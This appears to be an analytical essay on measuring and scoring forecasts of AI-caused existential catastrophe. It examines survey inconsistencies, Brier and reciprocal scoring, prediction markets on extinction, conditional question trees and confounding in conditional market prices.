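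Rosenberg and colleagues' study contains both kinds of evidence for the same 22 people. Across participants, the probability of 15% growth by 2070 had a correlation of 0.72 with the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. But when asked how learning that such growth would happen would change their estimate of catastrophe, only ten said it would rise, while eight said it would fall and four said it wouldn't change. If the correlation showed a causal effect, nearly everyone's estimate should rise. In the worried group, more people would lower their estimate (six) than raise it (five). The correlation is so high largely because the researchers recruited one group of worried people and one of sceptics, who disagreed about both growth and danger. The worried group's probabilities of such growth ranged from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%.

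The leaders' survey has the opposite problem of too little variation in its AGI dates. Its respondents were all going to the same summit, and their dates ran only from 2027 to 2045, so even a real connection between AGI dates and catastrophe risk would be hard to detect.

The risk question also didn't require AI to be the cause, and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One wouldn't count a future without humans as they exist today if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment that might not make the future bad.

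The bounds give a little more information about individuals. A leader's median year is the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance. If her overall risk is 25%, her risk given AGI by that year can be anything up to 50%. If her overall risk is 70%, it must be at least 40%, because the cases without AGI by then can contribute at most 50 of the 70 percentage points. Nine of the 59 leaders gave an overall risk of 70% or more. By the same reasoning, their risk if AGI comes after their median year, or never, must also be at least 40%, so none of them can think that a later arrival would make humanity safe. For the other 50, one more question, such as the risk if AGI arrived ten years later than expected, would have been far more informative than the correlation.

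### Showing respondents their contradictions

A web form could run these tests while the respondent can still explain her answers. The person who gave AGI chances of 40% and 80%, with risks of 30% and 12%, could make her answers consistent by changing any one of the four figures. She could raise the 12% to at least 15%, lower the 30% to 24% or less, lower her chance of AGI by 2043 to 32% or less, or raise her chance of AGI by 2070 to 100%. Each change implies a different view, and an analyst who adjusts the numbers afterwards has to guess which one she would have chosen. The analyst may end up changing a figure she had thought carefully about to fit one she mistyped.

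A warning alone might lead her to change one figure just enough to clear it. If she raised the 12% to exactly 15%, the form would accept it, even though her answers would then imply no risk from AGI arriving between 2043 and 2070. It would be better to show her the derived figure in words, as in "Your answers imply a 0% risk if AGI arrives between 2043 and 2070", and ask whether she believes it. Lifland checked his own answers in a similar way, by recombining those for the five periods and comparing the total with his overall estimate.

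This would catch slips and many cases where someone gave a joint probability instead of a conditional one. For example, a respondent might believe there is a 50% chance of AGI and a 20% risk given AGI. If she reports the joint 10% as her conditional answer and also gives an overall risk of 10%, she would see that she has implied a 10% risk even without AGI. Her answers are mathematically possible, but she would probably object to the derived figure. A form can't detect a definition she misread the same way throughout.

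The best evidence on whether coherent answers are also more accurate comes from language models. Paleka and colleagues asked models from 2024 sets of related questions, each question separately, and checked the answers against ten rules, including the product rule for conditional probabilities. Models that contradicted themselves less also forecast real events better. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some rules, including those for conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

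However, forcing the models to be consistent didn't make their forecasts of real events more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules. Good forecasters probably contradict themselves less because they understand the subject, and adjusting a model's answers doesn't improve its understanding.

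People might gain more than the models did, because a person who sees a strange implication can think again about AI, whereas the adjustment only changed the models' numbers. To test this, an organiser could show the implied figures to a random half of respondents, on questions that resolve within a year or two, and compare the two halves' accuracy. The organiser should also keep everyone's first answers, because the revised ones won't show how often people misunderstood the question.

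## Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

Forecasting sites normally check a forecast against what happens, but a conditional forecast can only be checked if its condition comes true. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the site's scoring rule with a pair of questions about Google's parent company, Alphabet. Forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if Bing did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If Bing falls short of 5%, the site scores the 44% forecast and annuls the 56% forecast, which then doesn't affect forecasters' scores.

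This rule rewards forecasters who read "given" in its mathematical sense, because a forecast counts only if its condition holds. Someone who gives the joint probability by mistake will, on average, get a worse score.

However, annulment leaves very little to score when the condition is a date for AGI. AGI can first arrive only once, so forecasts for at most one of Lifland's five periods can be scored. A forecast conditional on an exact date, such as 1 January 2030, will almost certainly never be scored. An organiser can't annul a question about AGI by 2070 until 2070. If AGI arrives in 2032, the organiser still has to wait for the catastrophe or its deadline. The Metaculus version of Lifland's question runs until 2125.

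Extinction would also leave nobody to receive a score. Under the Brier rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a catastrophe counted as 1 and its absence as 0. If a forecaster believes the risk is r and answers q, her expected penalty is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²,

which is smallest when q = r, so honesty is her best policy. But the first term is the penalty she would receive after a catastrophe. If she cares only about penalties she lives to see, just (1 − r)q² remains, and her best answer is 0% whatever she believes. Most forecasters probably don't reason this way, but then it is their honesty that keeps the answers truthful, and the scoring rule contributes nothing.

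### What a careless answer costs

Suppose there are survivors, and a site pays each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier penalty for whichever period AGI arrives in. One forecaster shares Lifland's 2022 probabilities for when AGI will arrive. For each period, she gives a quick answer that is 30 percentage points away from what she would believe after an hour's thought. Under the Brier rule, an error raises her expected penalty by its square, here 0.3² = 0.09, which lowers her expected payment by $90 only if AGI arrives in that period.

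| AGI arrives | Chance that the period counts | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | $0.90 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | $7.20 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | $25.20 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | $22.50 |
| After 2060 | 38% | $34.20 |

Few people would spend an hour thinking about the period before 2025 to save 90 cents, even though that period had the highest median risk in Lifland's thread. The $34.20 is also a weak incentive because the site would pay it at least 38 years later. At 5% interest, it was worth less than $6 in 2022.

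The site could multiply the stakes for the first period by 28 to match those for the 2030s. It would then have to pay up to $28,000 per forecaster if AGI came early, and forecasters who thought early arrival even less likely would still have little reason to try.

A scoring rule can reward honesty without rewarding effort. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's newsletter column on forecasting, made a similar complaint about Metaculus's scoring at the time. It argued that market traders profit only by knowing more than other traders, whereas Metaculus encouraged quick guesses even if they worsened the crowd's forecast. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions.

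### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts without waiting for the questions to resolve. An organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The organiser could score forecasts for all five of Lifland's periods immediately, and a careless answer about an unlikely period would hurt a forecaster's score as much as a careless answer about any other period.

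They give an example of why rewarding agreement might produce accurate forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they would win in each case. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

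The example depends on people who work hard reaching the same answer, which is doubtful for AI risk. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, worried and sceptical participants still disagreed widely after eight weeks of debate.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about events a few weeks ahead, on subjects such as COVID-19, the weather and share prices. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy and another, the reciprocal group, for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, while a control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the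 accuracy group but better than the control group.

This is good evidence that predicting a well-informed panel's forecasts can work as well as predicting events. But the superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy prizes, so the reciprocal group was trying to match people who expected their forecasts to be checked against actual outcomes. Neither group expects such a check when forecasting the year 2100.

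Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for hiding what they think. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1% should answer 1% to get the best score. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, whom others will expect to be unbiased. But a good record on elections and oil prices gives less assurance that a forecaster will be unbiased about AI.

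Private information creates a similar incentive. An AI company employee who knows about an alarming unpublished result would score better by ignoring it if she expects the other group not to know about it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams that share information will rarely miss anything useful. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument applies to an obscure article, but not to a company secret that nobody on the other team could find.

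The 2022 persuasion tournament gave forecasters less incentive to hide their views by asking for their own estimates separately from their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say. For questions about years after 2030, the reciprocal score depended on those predictions. Hadshar compares everyone's median estimates for 2100 with those of the best-scoring fifth of each group.

| By 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Best-scoring fifth (16) | All experts (about 30) | Best-scoring fifth (5) |
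|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, these figures are a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. Hadshar says there is evidence of this link for short-range forecasts, but not enough to establish it for forecasts over decades.

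The scores may partly measure how well forecasters know one another. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts together. An expert who already shared their low estimates would probably find those estimates easier to predict, and so could score well just by agreeing with them.

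The organisers did not apply this scoring to the risk given AGI by 2070, because they asked about that only in the unrewarded survey afterwards. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method, though they say the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

### Markets on doom

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has listed "Doom if AGI by 2040?" at 45%. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, describes a standard conditional market as one where traders get their money back if the condition fails. If that rule applied here, a share paid $1, and "doom" meant extinction, the possible results would be as follows.

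| | Buys Yes for 45 cents | Buys No for 55 cents |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2040 | Gets 45 cents back | Gets 55 cents back |
| AGI, and humanity survives | Loses 45 cents | Gains 45 cents |
| AGI, and humanity dies out | Is owed $1, but is dead | Loses 55 cents, but is dead |

A buyer of Yes can at best get her money back, unless she sells her share first. Traders who care only about profit should therefore push the price towards zero, however dangerous they think AGI is.

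No shares in extinction markets are also unattractive because, as Scrooge McDuck points out in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, holders have to wait a long time and can earn more elsewhere. At a price of 12% for extinction by 2100, a No share costs 88 cents and pays $1 about 75 years later, a return of under 0.2% a year. Scrooge McDuck, who runs several markets on Manifold, says that doom prices "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called many doom markets "mana-weighted polls", mana being Manifold's play money. In such markets, traders who have more mana, or care more about the question, have more influence on the price.

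Some of the prices contradict each other, as answers to polls often do. The creator of a Manifold market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 noted that its price was below that of a market on extinction from AI alone. Traders would normally remove such a contradiction by buying Yes in the cheaper market and No in the dearer one. Here the Yes share is worthless to anyone who survives. (The creator did think of one exception. If every human had been uploaded to a computer, no biological humans would remain, and the uploads could collect.)

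*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong review of such forecasts, found market prices of 12% to 13% for AI wiping out humanity by each of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. The review takes this to mean that traders see little danger after 2060. The similar prices may equally mean that nobody has a reason to work out how the later dates differ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem with a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market closes early, at the start of 2027, and returns everyone's stakes. Until then, someone who buys Yes at 13% and sells at 20% can profit without waiting for extinction. When the review appeared, the price was 13%, compared with 5% in an ordinary market on the same event. The difference might come from the better incentive to buy Yes, or from Yudkowsky's market attracting people who share his views.

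Another Manifold market, on extinction given artificial superintelligence by 2030, copied this design and stood at 32%. It closes before the date in the question, so it may never establish whether superintelligence arrived, let alone whether extinction followed. Its traders are predicting how other traders' opinions will change. This is much like reciprocal scoring, except that nobody picked the other traders for their judgement.

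Other markets can pay their winners because they ask something different:

- Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* returns all stakes if everyone is dead. Traders put 42% on a slump in AI progress and 30% on benign superintelligence, but the prices give no probability that humanity will survive.
- Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays according to the median answer in the next large survey of AI researchers. Traders gave a 69% chance that it would exceed 5%, its level in the 2023 survey. This is a bet about a conditional risk, because the survey tells researchers to assume that human-level AI will exist, but the payment depends on their opinion of the risk.
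- Scrooge McDuck offers markets on smaller AI disasters, from which a reader could extrapolate. If the chance of at least 1,000 deaths were 50%, and it halved with every tenfold rise in deaths, the chance of eight billion would be about 0.4%. Someone who expects AI to do little harm until it suddenly kills everyone would reject that curve, and a market on smaller disasters couldn't prove them wrong.

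### Replacing a distant question with nearer ones

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that would change their minds about the distant risk. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would shift the estimate substantially and were at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event on the list had happened. These events form a "conditional tree" that branches from nearer events towards the distant outcome.

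The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and the risk of extinction if it did or didn't happen. A question scores highly if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. One event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 60%, while another has a 30% chance and would raise it to only 20%. Learning whether the first event happens would change the forecast by one percentage point on average, compared with six for the second, including the fall in risk if the event doesn't happen.

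On the institute's version of this measure, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the factor was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The platforms' questions were easy to outperform because nobody had chosen them for how informative they would be about extinction.

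Even the best questions provide little information. The highest-scoring one, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments failing to respond adequately, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that one of the best questions for 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap between worried and sceptical participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

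A conditional tree also leaves part of the forecast unscored. One question in the tree is whether, by 2030, AI will have locked many people in some country out of their bank accounts, elections, homes or jobs. In 2030, organisers can score the probability each person gave to this. But they can't test the forecast that such a lockout would raise the risk of extinction from, say, 5% to 15%. They can only check whether people then revise their estimates as they said they would.

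Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* let traders estimate that second part, but hardly anyone participated and the prices were barely consistent with each other. They implied a 45% risk of extinction by 2100 if developers shut down an AI for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if they don't. They also implied a 13% risk if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk must lie between the two figures in each pair, so it must be exactly 13%. That would require traders to be certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will happen.

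### Correlation in conditional prices

A conditional market could mislead someone deciding what to do even if its traders were well paid and the winners survived. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate even if she is sure that masks save lives. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same argument earlier about a president's election and the risk of nuclear attack, which might both depend on who was ruling North Korea.

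The same could happen with a treaty to delay AGI. Suppose that AI looks dangerous in half of all futures and safe in the other half, and that a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points in both.

| | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks dangerous | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| AI looks safe | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Most treaties are signed in the dangerous futures, so the risk is 32% given a treaty and 15% without one. Both prices would be correct as conditional probabilities, but a government that mistook the difference for the treaty's effect would refuse to sign a treaty that makes everyone safer.

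Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using such markets to make decisions, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a lottery decided whether to adopt the treaty, adoption would be equally likely in dangerous and safe futures, and the prices would be 20% and 25%. Hanson is correct, and a grantmaker choosing among projects could use this method. But governments won't settle treaties by lottery, and nobody can randomise the year AGI arrives. Holding the lottery only occasionally would annul most of the bets, which gives traders less incentive to think about them.

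Defenders of these markets also argue that the prices only have to rank a decision maker's options correctly. In the treaty example, the ranking is wrong. It would be right if traders already knew whether AI looked dangerous, because the prices would then be 35% and 40% if it did, or 5% and 10% if it didn't.

Karger and colleagues prefer to change the question to one about the effect of an intervention. Two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths under existing policy, and then under the assumption that the government immediately adopted a given policy with everything else equal. They did this for eleven policies and two combinations. Reciprocal scoring made it possible to reward answers about policies that no government adopted. An organiser could ask about a crash programme to build AGI in the same way, although the scores would still depend only on what other forecasters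 thought.

### What surveys and contests reward

Most of the figures for risk given AGI come from surveys that didn't reward accuracy. Karger and colleagues' experiment suggests that forecasts can be worse without such rewards. The control group spent a median of 37 minutes on the questions, compared with 41 in the accuracy group and 44 in the reciprocal group, and forecast less well than both. AI safety researchers probably need less encouragement to think about AI than online volunteers need to think about oil prices, but they may want the published result to come out a certain way. One of the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 could have raised the group's average by about half a percentage point, without penalty, by answering 60% instead of 30%. The median is harder to move, which is a good reason to report it.

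Signing their answers puts respondents' reputations at risk, which may make them more careful. Signing may also make them reluctant to publish a figure that colleagues would find absurd, especially since nobody is likely to prove those colleagues wrong for decades.

The essay contests offered much larger rewards, but for changing the judges' minds. An entrant who agreed with Beckstead's 15% had no prize threshold to cross, while one torn between 15% and 40% could win half a million dollars by making the best case for 40%. Such essays can be very useful to a funder who wants arguments against its own view, but their probabilities are less useful because the prize gives entrants a reason to leave out their doubts. A future contest could require each entrant to forecast several events in the next two years that bear on the argument, and hold back part of the prize until those forecasts resolve.
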